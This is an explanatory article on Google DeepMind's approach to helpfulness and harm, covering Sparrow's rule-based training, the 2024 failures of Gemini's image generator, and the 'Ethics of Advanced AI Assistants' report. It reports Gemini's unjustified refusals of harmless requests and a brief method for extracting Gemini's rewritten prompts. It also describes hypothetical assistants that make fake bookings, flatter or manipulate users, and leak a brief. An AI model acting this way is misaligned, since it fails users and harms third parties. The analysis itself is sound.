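# Google DeepMind on helpfulness and harm in AI assistants, from Sparrow to Gemini

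## How Sparrow was trained to be helpful and to follow 23 rules

Developers want AI assistants to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict. An assistant that replies "I can't answer that" to every question is harmless but nearly useless, and a malicious user can steer one that always engages into harmful language. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the conflict this way and reports an attempt to ease it with a chatbot called Sparrow.

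DeepMind trained Sparrow using reinforcement learning from human feedback. No program can compute whether an answer is good, so people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Sparrow came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind merged with Google's Brain team in April 2023 (Google DeepMind, 2023), and the combined unit builds the Gemini models. The team behind the Gemini app joined the unit in October 2024, according to *The AI opportunity*, a note to staff from Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2024). Demis Hassabis led the unit until August 2026 and Koray Kavukcuoglu has led it since, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Both were research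 advisers on the Sparrow paper. Google itself sets the app's content policy, and the goal in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* is to be "maximally helpful" while avoiding real-world harm or offence.

DeepMind presented Sparrow as a "research model and proof of concept" in *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's supervisors, said it was not ready for deployment.

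### The rules

The researchers started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it a hand-written prompt showing a well-behaved agent in conversation and let it search Google. This prompted model, without further training, is the baseline in most of their comparisons.

They then broke three broad goals (helpful, correct and harmless) into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand on its own.

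| Type of rule | Number | One of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No microaggressions against historically marginalised groups |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | "Do not make statements which are threatening" |
| Posing as human | 4 | "Do not build a relationship to the user" |
| Misinformation | 7 | "Do not offer financial advice" |
| General harm | 1 | No statement that could be considered harmful |
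| Helpfulness | 4 | "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily" |

The researchers derived the helpfulness rules from failures they saw in the baseline. This approach did not work for harm, because the baseline rarely produced harmful language unless a user provoked it. They took the harm rules from published work on harmful language instead, then searched for conversations in which their model would break them.

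Some of the rules, such as the one against threats, take nothing useful away from users, but others forbid things a user may well want. Sparrow must not "claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs", which rules out a good deal of ordinary conversation. The rule on medicine, which an in-house legal expert helped to word, forbids medical advice and any impression of medical expertise, and tells Sparrow to "instead suggest asking a doctor". It permits general questions about biology and medicine, though the difference is small in practice. Sparrow declined to help when a user mentioned weeks of sadness and asked whether this might be depression, but it listed the symptoms of depression when the user asked for them.

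### From ratings to a training reward

Paid raters supplied two kinds of data. All were UK residents with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. In one task, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next statements. The measure of helpfulness was the preference rate, which is how often raters chose a model's answer over competing answers. In the other task, called adversarial probing, a rater saw a single rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. The violation rate is the share of these conversations in which the model broke the rule.

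The team collected roughly 50,000 comparisons and 14,576 probing conversations, and reused another 23,412 comparisons from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind question-answering system. In the final evaluation, raters choosing among three answers agreed on the best one 67% of the time. That is well above chance, but the raters still disagreed often, so "helpful" here means what they preferred on average.

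DeepMind trained a separate reward model on each kind of data, adapting both models from Chinchilla. The preference model gives each answer an Elo score, as in chess rankings, so the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would choose one answer over the other. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule is supplied as text, a single model can cover all 23.

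Reinforcement learning then ran on conversations from several sources: questions from a public dataset, fragments of raters' chats (friendly and hostile), provocative questions from a copy of Chinchilla, and dialogues in which Sparrow played both the user and the agent. For each answer that Sparrow gave as the agent, the reward was

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \tilde{R}_{\text{pr}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - \left(\beta T + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}\right)$$

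Here $\tilde{R}_{\text{pr}}$ is the preference score and $\tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the score for obeying rule $i$ out of $n$. The tildes show that the scores are normalised. The researchers subtracted a running mean and divided by a running standard deviation because the two reward models had different output ranges. The last bracket contains a small penalty $\beta$ for each of the answer's $T$ tokens (word fragments), which encourages brevity, and a large penalty $\gamma$ for a badly formatted answer. A separate penalty limited how far the model drifted from its starting point, because reinforcement learning can otherwise lead a model to produce only one high-scoring reply.

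This sum adds preference and rule-following, so no rule is absolute. A strong enough preference for an answer can outweigh a rule violation.

### Choosing among eight answers

Training was only half of the system. In use, Sparrow drafted eight answers to each message, four of them without any search and four based on search results. It then showed the user the draft with the highest combined score:

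$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pr}}} + e^{\text{AVG}(R_{\text{pr}})}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The fraction turns the preference score into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means an answer of average appeal. The bracketed term is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the answer obeys each rule.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works with 23 rules. Suppose answer A scores one point above average on preference, which gives a factor of 0.73. It has a 0.10 chance of obeying one of the rules and a 0.99 chance of obeying each of the other 22. The geometric mean of those 23 probabilities is about 0.90, and multiplying it by 0.73 gives A a score of about 0.66. Answer B is average on preference, which gives a factor of 0.50, and has a 0.99 chance of obeying each rule, so it scores about 0.50. A therefore ranks higher,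 even though it will very probably break a rule.

This happens because the formula takes the 23rd root of the product of the probabilities, which spreads one low probability over all the rules. In this example, A's chance of obeying the rule in question would have to fall to about 0.00016 before B scored higher. Without the root, B would score about 0.40 and A about 0.06. The root prevents each added rule from shrinking the scores and reducing the influence of preference, but it also makes one likely violation count for less as the list of rules grows. The training reward also averages over rules, though its normalisation makes the size of the effect harder to determine from the formula.

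### What the tests found

The researchers tested helpfulness and rule-following on different conversations. For helpfulness, they used 200 opening questions, half from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, and half from raters told to ask factual questions. Raters compared each model's answer with answers from two versions of the baseline, one that always searched and one that never did. For rule-following, raters tried to make the model break one of 18 rules, which were all of the 23 except the general-harm rule and the four helpfulness rules.

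Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the probing conversations. DeepMind reported that the original dialogue model did so roughly three times as often. The version of Sparrow with both reinforcement learning and eight-way reranking did best on the two measures taken together. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the researchers found no significant difference between Sparrow and the baseline.

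A further experiment measured the effect of each part of the training, with search and reranking switched off. Training on raters' preferences alone made the answers far more popular but also increased rule violations. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and so did adding hostile conversations to the training material. Using both gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting model to the baseline. This is the study's best evidence that pleasing raters conflicts with following the rules, because people reward answers that break the rules and a developer who optimises only for approval will get more of them.

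Glaese and colleagues did not consider their balance final. They wrote that a long-term approach should make the trade-off "test-time configurable", meaning that someone could adjust it while the system is in use, without retraining it. They also saw an advantage in having collected separate ratings for each rule, since a developer can change the weights of the rules afterwards.

The preference test used ordinary factual questions and the probing test counted only broken rules, so neither provides much information about sensitive questions that Sparrow declined but could have answered safely. Google DeepMind now reports such unjustified refusals separately, for instance in its 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

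When Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, raters judged 78% of its answers plausible and supported by that evidence. The baseline scored 61% when it always searched and 70% when it chose whether to search. A supported answer can still be false, since the web page may be wrong, so some of the authors checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but added that someone trying to catch it in an error could do so easily.

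Five rules saw no improvement: those against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues offered three explanations:

- Search often turned up convincing pages that supported a medical answer or even a stereotype.
- Concern for the raters' well-being had limited the data they collected on some rules, these five among them.
- Many of the people who compared answers had never worked on the rules, and may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

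The shortage of data does not explain much on its own. The rule against medical advice had 1,168 ratings and the one against legal advice had 1,022, while the rule against threats had 517 and is not on the list of failures. For the two advice rules, the other explanations look stronger because the forbidden answer is often the useful one. In one conversation, a user who had been slapped asked how to sue. Citing a legal website, Sparrow said the slap could be battery and explained how to seek damages for emotional distress. The rater marked the reply as definitely breaking the rule, but a rater who had never seen the rule might choose it as the best.

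### Many specific rules or one general one

A single rule against causing harm would be simpler and less work than 23 rules. The researchers tested that alternative on 1,078 conversations with the baseline model. In about half, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break the general rule, with the specific harms listed as examples. Two other raters then judged each conversation against every harm rule.

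Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules than when they judged the general rule. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 when the researchers combined the judgements on specific rules into one verdict on whether any had been broken, and 0.37 when raters judged the same conversations against the general rule. Even an alpha of 0.53 leaves a lot of disagreement about what counts as a violation.

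A classifier also performed better when it was trained with specific rules. The model that received the text of each rule reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for one that learned only a general label of safe or unsafe. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen rule-breaking conversation than to a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. Needing less data is useful when people have to provoke and read the abuse it contains. The comparison used 538 conversations, with 30% of them held back for the test, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

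Specific instructions also led raters to test for harms they would otherwise have missed. Few thought of coaxing the model into giving financial advice unless the task named it, even though the general instructions listed it as an example. The general rule was still useful as a catch-all, since at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at it revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

### Bias, gaps and the authorship of the rules

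All the results so far concern instance harm, which a reader can see in a single answer, such as an insult. Distributional harm shows only across many answers, so a rater looking at one conversation can't catch it. For example, a chatbot that obeys the rule on stereotypes will never claim that women make bad scientists, but it may still rarely name women when users ask about notable scientists. The failure of Gemini's image generator in February 2024 also involved distributional harm.

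In DeepMind's own tests, training made Sparrow somewhat more prone to stereotypes. DeepMind scored bias from −1 (every answer goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every answer fits it), with 0 for an even balance. On Winogender, a set of sentences that test whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. At 0.10, the model was right ten percentage points more often when the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

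The second test, BBQ, has questions about people from different social groups. Many are deliberately ambiguous, so the correct answer is "I don't know". On the ambiguous questions, the average score rose from about 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

The score on the ambiguous questions rose because reinforcement learning made the model much less willing to admit that it did not know, which bears directly on the conflict between helpfulness and harm. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%. The score is the model's lean towards stereotypes multiplied by its error rate, and the error rate nearly tripled while the score only doubled. This rough comparison suggests that the model guessed much more often but that its guesses were no more stereotyped than before. However, the baseline declined every BBQ question without worked examples in the prompt, so the researchers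 first showed the models five correct answers, which ordinary users would not do.

The rules were also incomplete, because Glaese and colleagues had chosen them only to test a method. They wrote that the rules would need "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". None of the specific rules covers DeepMind's own example of a good refusal, in which Sparrow declines to explain how to hotwire a car. The rule model worked with 23 rules, but the researchers expected that hundreds or thousands would require a new design. The work was only in English.

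The researchers also did not settle who should write the rules. They wrote this set themselves, with advice from legal and subject experts, and 81% of the raters who applied it were white. They wanted users and affected groups to have a say in later versions, but warned that participation would not solve every problem, and they left open how to balance the demands of different groups. They acknowledged that it matters who writes the rules, because the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as beneficial ones.

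## Why Gemini's image generator failed in February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini (formerly Bard) gained the ability to make pictures of people, which Google switched off three weeks later. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported that Gemini had drawn Black versions of America's Founding Fathers, a female Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi period. Gemini had also often refused to draw white people. Google had been trying to prevent a distributional harm, but its correction produced individual pictures that anyone could see were false.

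### From launch to apology

Complaints spread on X on 20 and 21 February. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to make Gemini acknowledge that white people exist. In a post that appears in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Google's communications team at first defended showing a wide range of people as "generally a good thing", but said Gemini was "missing the mark here". On the morning of 22 February, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

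The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He apologised for pictures that were "embarrassing and wrong" and promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. On 27 February Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". He promised updated product guidelines, better launch processes and better testing. Google published guidelines for the Gemini app that July.

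### Two separate faults

Gemini generated its pictures with Imagen 2, a Google image model. According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He said two things went wrong.

One cause was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, with no exception for prompts where a range is wrong. A request for German soldiers of the 1930s doesn't mention race, and neither does "someone walking a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a prompt that should produce varied people. The tuning treated both alike, but German soldiers of the 1930s were almost all white, so showing them as racially varied made the picture false.

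The other fault was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google intended and had wrongly treated harmless prompts as sensitive. When asked for a white family, a prompt that specifies race and so leaves no range of people to add, Gemini refused: "I'm unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race." Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reported that it drew a Black family when asked. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that Gemini also produced a "glamour shot" of Chinese, Jewish and South African couples, but not of white ones.

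These refusals were unjustified, since Gemini could have answered the requests safely. Removing the tuning to show a range of people would not necessarily have stopped them, and making the model less cautious would not have corrected the images of soldiers. Google also explained the refusals less fully than it explained those images. Raghavan did not say why the model had become more cautious, and general caution does not explain why Gemini would draw a Black family but not a white one.

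### Why Google wanted a range

Image models learn from huge collections of pictures and tend to repeat what is most common in them. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, prompts for a "CEO" usually produced white men and prompts for an "angry man" often produced Black men, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A single picture of a white chief executive isn't wrong, but it is harmful for a model to produce one every time.

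A correction that ignores the content of the prompt removes that harm but makes some pictures false. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives each person a 50% chance of being white, whatever the user asks for. Requests for "a doctor" then produce a mixed set of pictures, none of them false, but a picture of four Founding Fathers shows all four as white only one time in sixteen. A single screenshot can show that error, whereas the benefit is visible only across many pictures, like the bias that DeepMind's raters could not see in single Sparrow conversations.

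Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much asking for diversity reduced historical accuracy in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They could not test Gemini because Google had shut off its pictures of people. Each of their 756 test cases paired a historical event with a group of participants, and they used Wikipedia to check who had taken part. Adding a request for people from diverse racial groups cut DALL-E 3's accuracy about which groups were present from 65% to 57%. Its pictures already showed about 1.3 more racial groups than the history supported, and the request raised that number to about 2. These figures are approximate because software classified the faces.

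The same experiment also suggests that this loss of accuracy can be avoided. When a language model first retrieved facts about the participants and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to 69% with the diversity instruction still in place, higher than DALL-E 3's accuracy without the instruction.

*Beyond Overcorrection* supports the same explanation. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 test prompts: 20 left sex and race open ("farmer"), and 40 fixed one or the other ("nun", "samurai"). Adding attributes at random to Stable Diffusion's pictures produced people who didn't fit the prompt. Asking a language model which attributes the prompt left open, then rewriting the prompt accordingly, gave the best results for both variety and accuracy.

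Some researchers doubt that the two aims conflict as often as the Gemini affair suggests. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), a participant who saw a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus thought it was true to life, and another image drew attention to other sides of the suffragette movement's history without hiding its racism. Many participants still worried about diversity overriding fact. The study proposed engaging users with the political context of their request, which helps most when the history is in dispute and would not have fixed the picture of the Nazi-era soldier.

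### What is known of the mechanism

Google referred only to "tuning", and Raghavan did not say whether this meant training Imagen 2 further or changing the instructions around it. Neither he nor Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, mentioned rewriting users' prompts. Krawczyk wrote on X that Google would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended prompts and "further tune" for historical ones.

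Outsiders reported that Gemini's image prompts were being rewritten. Two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev published a way to make Gemini reveal the prompt it used for a picture. He found that Google's changes to a user's prompt explicitly added ethnicities, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. The report in the AI Incident Database said only that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Platformer stated the rewriting as fact and also blamed it for the refusals, a link that Google did not make. Its writer advertised a podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, on "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity", but that wording is the host's, not Hassabis's.

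The most detailed description comes from *Google's Culture of Fear*, an openly hostile article by Solana that relies on unnamed employees. In this account, Gemini passed each picture request to a smaller language model that only rewrote requests. It turned "Show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, such as one for an Asian mechanic and another for an African American woman with a wrench. The image model then drew whatever the rewritten requests described. A third language model had generated the rewriter's training examples, using a diversity statement several pages long.

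OpenAI rewrote prompts before Google did. Since July 2022, it had added such terms to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. Limiting the additions to those prompts would not have prevented Gemini's error, because "the Founding Fathers" specifies neither. Gostev's observation and Solana's sources both indicate that Gemini rewrote prompts, so rewriting probably caused the false pictures. Solana is the only source for the three-model design.

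### The dispute over causes

Many conservatives saw political bias at Google. Their best evidence is that Gemini's refusals were one-sided. Its text answers also supported their view. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, the chatbot replied that it was "difficult to say definitively". Google's co-founder Sergey Brin partly conceded the point at an event in San Francisco on 2 March. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported him saying that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases", that this was unintended, and that deep testing would turn up similar answers from ChatGPT or Grok.

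In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees said that Google put diversity, equity and inclusion above excellence. The technology newsletter Stratechery instead blamed Google's timidity and fear of being accused of bias.

A company's culture is only indirect evidence about one product decision, though, and it is hard to see what political aim images of Black Nazis would serve. Raghavan listed "a white veterinarian with a dog" among the requests that Gemini should fulfil, and Platformer took Google's first statement as a sign that the refusals were a bug. But Google made both statements after the outcry, so they aren't proof of what it wanted beforehand. Bias can also be unintentional, since a team that worries mainly about offending minorities may never test how its product handles a request for a white family.

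In Barcelona on 26 February, Hassabis defended showing a range of people as a "well-intended feature" but said Google had applied it "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, largely agreed. He told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably had neither the time nor the resources to do it properly. The experiments by Wan and colleagues and by Friedrich and colleagues support this view of the false pictures, since a correction that took account of context did much better than one that ignored it. This view is less useful for explaining the refusals.

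Brin blamed the failure "mostly" on a lack of thorough testing, and experts who spoke to the Guardian for *‘We Definitely Messed Up’* (2024) said the same. Thorough testing should have included prompts as ordinary as the Pope and the Founding Fathers. But Solana's sources claimed that people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch. If they are right, Google knew of the fault and released the product anyway, so management was more at fault than testing. And if the excessive caution developed after launch, as Raghavan's "over time" may imply, only continued monitoring would have caught it.

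The evidence best supports blunt design as the cause of the false pictures, and poor testing or an ignored warning as the reason they reached the public. Why the generator refused requests for pictures of white people in particular remains unexplained, and the charge of bias, deliberate or not, is hardest to dismiss there.

### The return of the feature and the US government's response

Hassabis expected Gemini to generate images of people again within the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). Google began restoring the feature six months later, at the end of August 2024, with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English.

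On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts the language models that US federal agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, cites "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the passage to Gemini and to a Meta image tool. According to the order, developers had trained the model to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Google had made a narrower admission, that its tuning to show a range of people lacked an exception for prompts where a range was wrong.

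Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer truthfully and to prioritise historical accuracy, among other things. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Under this wording, a hidden instruction to diversify pictures would be harder to defend than a disclosed one.

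Yet the order defines a language model by its text responses, so it does not directly cover the kind of product in its leading example. The White House budget director's guidance of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), only partly closes this gap. It tells agencies to apply the guidance to image tools "where practicable". For language models, agencies must obtain the developer's usage policy, technical documentation, user resources and a channel for complaints about biased output. They may also ask about the model's hidden instructions and the results of bias tests.

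Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. *Unbiased AI Principles*, a Department of Energy contracting letter from May 2026, says agencies "must enforce" the two principles.

### The opposite error in newer models

Tests of Google's later image models have mostly found too little variety in the people they depict. In the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, Imagen 3 rarely added people who did not fit the prompt, but its images varied far too little when the prompt left sex and race open.

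Its successor, Imagen 4, could swing from one extreme to the other. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked for people in five occupations, first plainly and then with an instruction to show diversity:

| Imagen 4 pictures | White, plain prompt | White, with diversity instruction | Women, plain prompt | Women, with diversity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
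| Software engineer | 100% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The plain prompt for a nurse produced only Asian women. Each condition had just ten pictures, so the percentages are unreliable, but the swings for chief executives and engineers were strikingly large. The researchers supplied the instruction themselves, and their general request for diversity still replaced one narrow set of people with another.

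In a larger audit in January 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" to generate 1,600 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana. Software classified 95.9% of the people as white and none as Black or Asian, and 93.7% as women. It classified 96.9% of the people generated by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as white, but most as men. These racial labels are crude, since the software labeled nearly everyone from both models white even though Google's model produced a wider range of skin tones than OpenAI's, and generally darker ones.

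In Balestri's audit, a request for "a person" almost always produced a young white woman, which shows the original problem persisting in a Google model two years after the pause. The audit can't show that Google overreacted to the 2024 failure and removed its correction, because Balestri reached the model through Google's service for developers, where any adjustments made inside the Gemini app may not apply.

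## "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" on user interests and society's interests

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) is a book-length research report by 57 researchers, published two months after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It covers a kind of assistant that companies were only starting to build, and examines whose interests such an assistant should serve when its user, its developer and the rest of society want different things. Google cites the report when explaining its approach to Gemini, but the report doesn't set rules for the app.

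Iason Gabriel, the lead author, is a political philosopher who has worked at DeepMind since 2017. He and Geoff Keeling of Google Research wrote the chapter on value alignment, which contains the central argument.

### From answering to acting

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in natural language and whose function is to "plan and execute sequences of actions" for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. For example, to book a restaurant table for the evening, an assistant might ask what food the user likes, check their calendar, search for restaurants, go over the options with them and fill in the booking form.

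The definition leaves out moral standards because people disagree about what assistants ought to do, so an assistant can meet the definition and still do harm.

Mistakes matter more when an assistant can act, because they can take effect before anyone notices them. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice but can't easily recall an email an agent has sent. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a comment in *Nature*, describes a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant breaches privacy by sending it to people outside the in-house team. Checking with the lawyer first would have prevented this, but an assistant that asks about everything saves its user little work. Part of the conflict between helpfulness and avoiding harm is therefore about how often an assistant should check before it acts.

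### The argument for four parties

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared several views on what developers should align an assistant with, and the 2024 chapter builds on that work. The most obvious answer is the user's instructions, as the user meant them, but an instruction may rest on a false belief, or following it may hurt the user or somebody else.

In practice, developers rely heavily on preferences, as DeepMind did when it trained Sparrow on raters' choices. But people's choices are weak evidence of what is good for them. Someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to. Preferences can also be ill-informed or harmful, and people may adapt them to poor circumstances, wanting only what they think they can get.

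Serving the user's interests would avoid some of these problems, but a person's interests can conflict, as when they want something that is bad for their long-term health. If the assistant decides which interest comes first, the user may benefit but lose control of their own life. Gabriel and Keeling therefore propose that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits the user at their request and in the way they expect.

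That test does not protect anyone else, so they add that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". A familiar limit on loyalty is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm others. This still leaves out the developer, which has its own aims, such as revenue for a company or national priorities for a state. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that alignment is a four-way, or "tetradic", relationship among the AI system, the user, the developer and society.

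With four parties in view, they can describe misalignment by who gains and who loses. They name eight forms:

| Who gains | Who loses | Example, based on the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | User | An assistant steers its user towards goals that are easier to fulfil |
| AI system | Society | An assistant manipulates its user in a way that spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | A user gets public services ahead of people who have no assistant |
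| Developer | User | A company designs an assistant to keep its users dependent |
| Developer | Society | A company skips checks for fairness so that it can move faster |
| Society | User | An assistant restricts its user too tightly for the sake of national security |
| Nobody | User | A user loses skills by leaving too much to the assistant |
| Nobody | Society | An assistant treats some groups unfairly, to no one's benefit |

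For the first six forms, an assistant is misaligned only if it favours one party *disproportionately*, since almost anything it does will suit some people better than others. Avoiding all eight forms is necessary for alignment, but Gabriel and Keeling leave open whether it is enough.

Gabriel and Keeling's account has four parties (the AI, users, the developer and society) but protects only users and society. The table includes no case in which the developer loses out. If strong privacy protections please users but deprive a company of valuable data, the assistant may fail commercially, but Gabriel and Keeling would not call it misaligned for that reason. They also assume that the AI has no moral standing, so frustrating its aims does not matter in itself.

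Gabriel and Keeling do not discuss unjustified refusals, but their scheme can cover them. A refusal that serves an exaggerated social goal favours society over the user. A refusal that serves no purpose, as apparently happened when Gemini refused to draw a white family, harms the user and benefits nobody.

### "Helpful, honest and harmless"

Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had proposed a simpler standard in 2021, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling accept that it has worked well for chatbots and call it "a useful starting point", but doubt that it will be enough for more capable assistants. Under this standard, a helpful assistant tries to answer every question that is not harmful, so which questions it tries to answer depends largely on what counts as harm, and to whom.

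"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" finds the standard's examples of harm incomplete, especially for effects that build up over long use or across society. The standard's underlying aim is to promote human interests, but it doesn't define them, so it can't settle a conflict between someone's happiness and their health. It also values honesty only for its results and offers little on justice, compassion or beauty.

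Gabriel and Keeling's objection about conflicts between people applies most directly to assistants that act. Suppose an honest answer to one person would reveal another's secrets. An assistant could weigh the benefit of the answer against the harm of the disclosure, but they doubt that this is always possible, or right. They suggest that people have rights, including to privacy, which an assistant should respect even when violating them would do more good overall.

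### When the user's wish harms other people

Shannon Vallor, a University of Edinburgh philosopher who co-wrote the report, described a hard case in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table, then makes 50 more reservations under false names to keep the other tables empty.

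This assistant has followed the instruction, satisfied the preference and arguably served the user's interests. One safeguard is that the report calls for assistants to check before doing something surprising, and few people would expect fake bookings. But a selfish user might approve the plan. The assistant would still be favouring its user at society's expense, because the restaurant loses business and other diners lose a fair chance of a table.

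Booking the last free table also leaves somebody else without one, yet few would object. The account distinguishes this from making 50 fake bookings by whether the user gains a disproportionate advantage. Intuition is enough to judge the fake bookings, but closer cases need a shared principle. The Nature comment suggests a simple starting point, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do, but acknowledges that the law sometimes does not cover a case or is ambiguous.

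### When the user's wish harms the user

An assistant that learns to please people may simply flatter them. Gabriel calls this failure "social reward hacking", according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of the Guardian's June 2026 profile of him.

Companion chatbots can do deeper harm. Vallor described one that relieves loneliness and anxiety but isolates its user, who gradually loses the ability to find support from other people. Users who depend on a chatbot are also vulnerable to its developer's decisions. In 2023 an update to the companion chatbot Replika changed its language model and blocked erotic role play. Many users were reportedly devastated, and one described the change as a partner being "lobotomized".

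Sparrow's rules forbade it from building a relationship with the user, but Gabriel is less strict. In Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), he cited evidence that AI companions improve people's sense of well-being, as well as users' reports that they get on better with others as a result. Such reports can't show how the same people would have done with more human company.

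"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" sets out four values for judging relationships between users and assistants: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Benefit and flourishing can diverge, since an AI companion may give a user pleasure every day while weakening the abilities they need for a good life. Autonomy is the freedom to direct one's own life, and care means attending to the user's needs over time.

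This view differs from paternalism because it respects users' autonomy. This principle is a reason for an assistant not to override a user's choices for their own good, so the chapter's test requires the user to have asked for the benefit. It is also a reason not to build products that foster dependence, because dependence takes control away from the user. A developer that removes features designed to keep people hooked is therefore not being paternalistic.

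The difficult case is a user who understands the risks and still wants constant praise. Such praise seems to pass the test of request and expectation, but concern for the user's flourishing counts against it. Gabriel favours an assistant that sometimes "pushes back". Vallor doubted that a setting for more disagreement would help much, since people may choose only the disagreement they enjoy and avoid the kind they learn from. When parts of one person's well-being conflict, Gabriel and Keeling look to both the user and the principles that society chooses for guidance, which leaves this case open.

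### Many loyal assistants at once

Assistants that each serve their own user well can still produce a bad result together. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), DeepMind's summary of the report, gives the example of thousands of assistants that try to book the same service at once and crash it. This can happen even if no single assistant does anything wrong, so tests of one assistant with one user would miss the problem.

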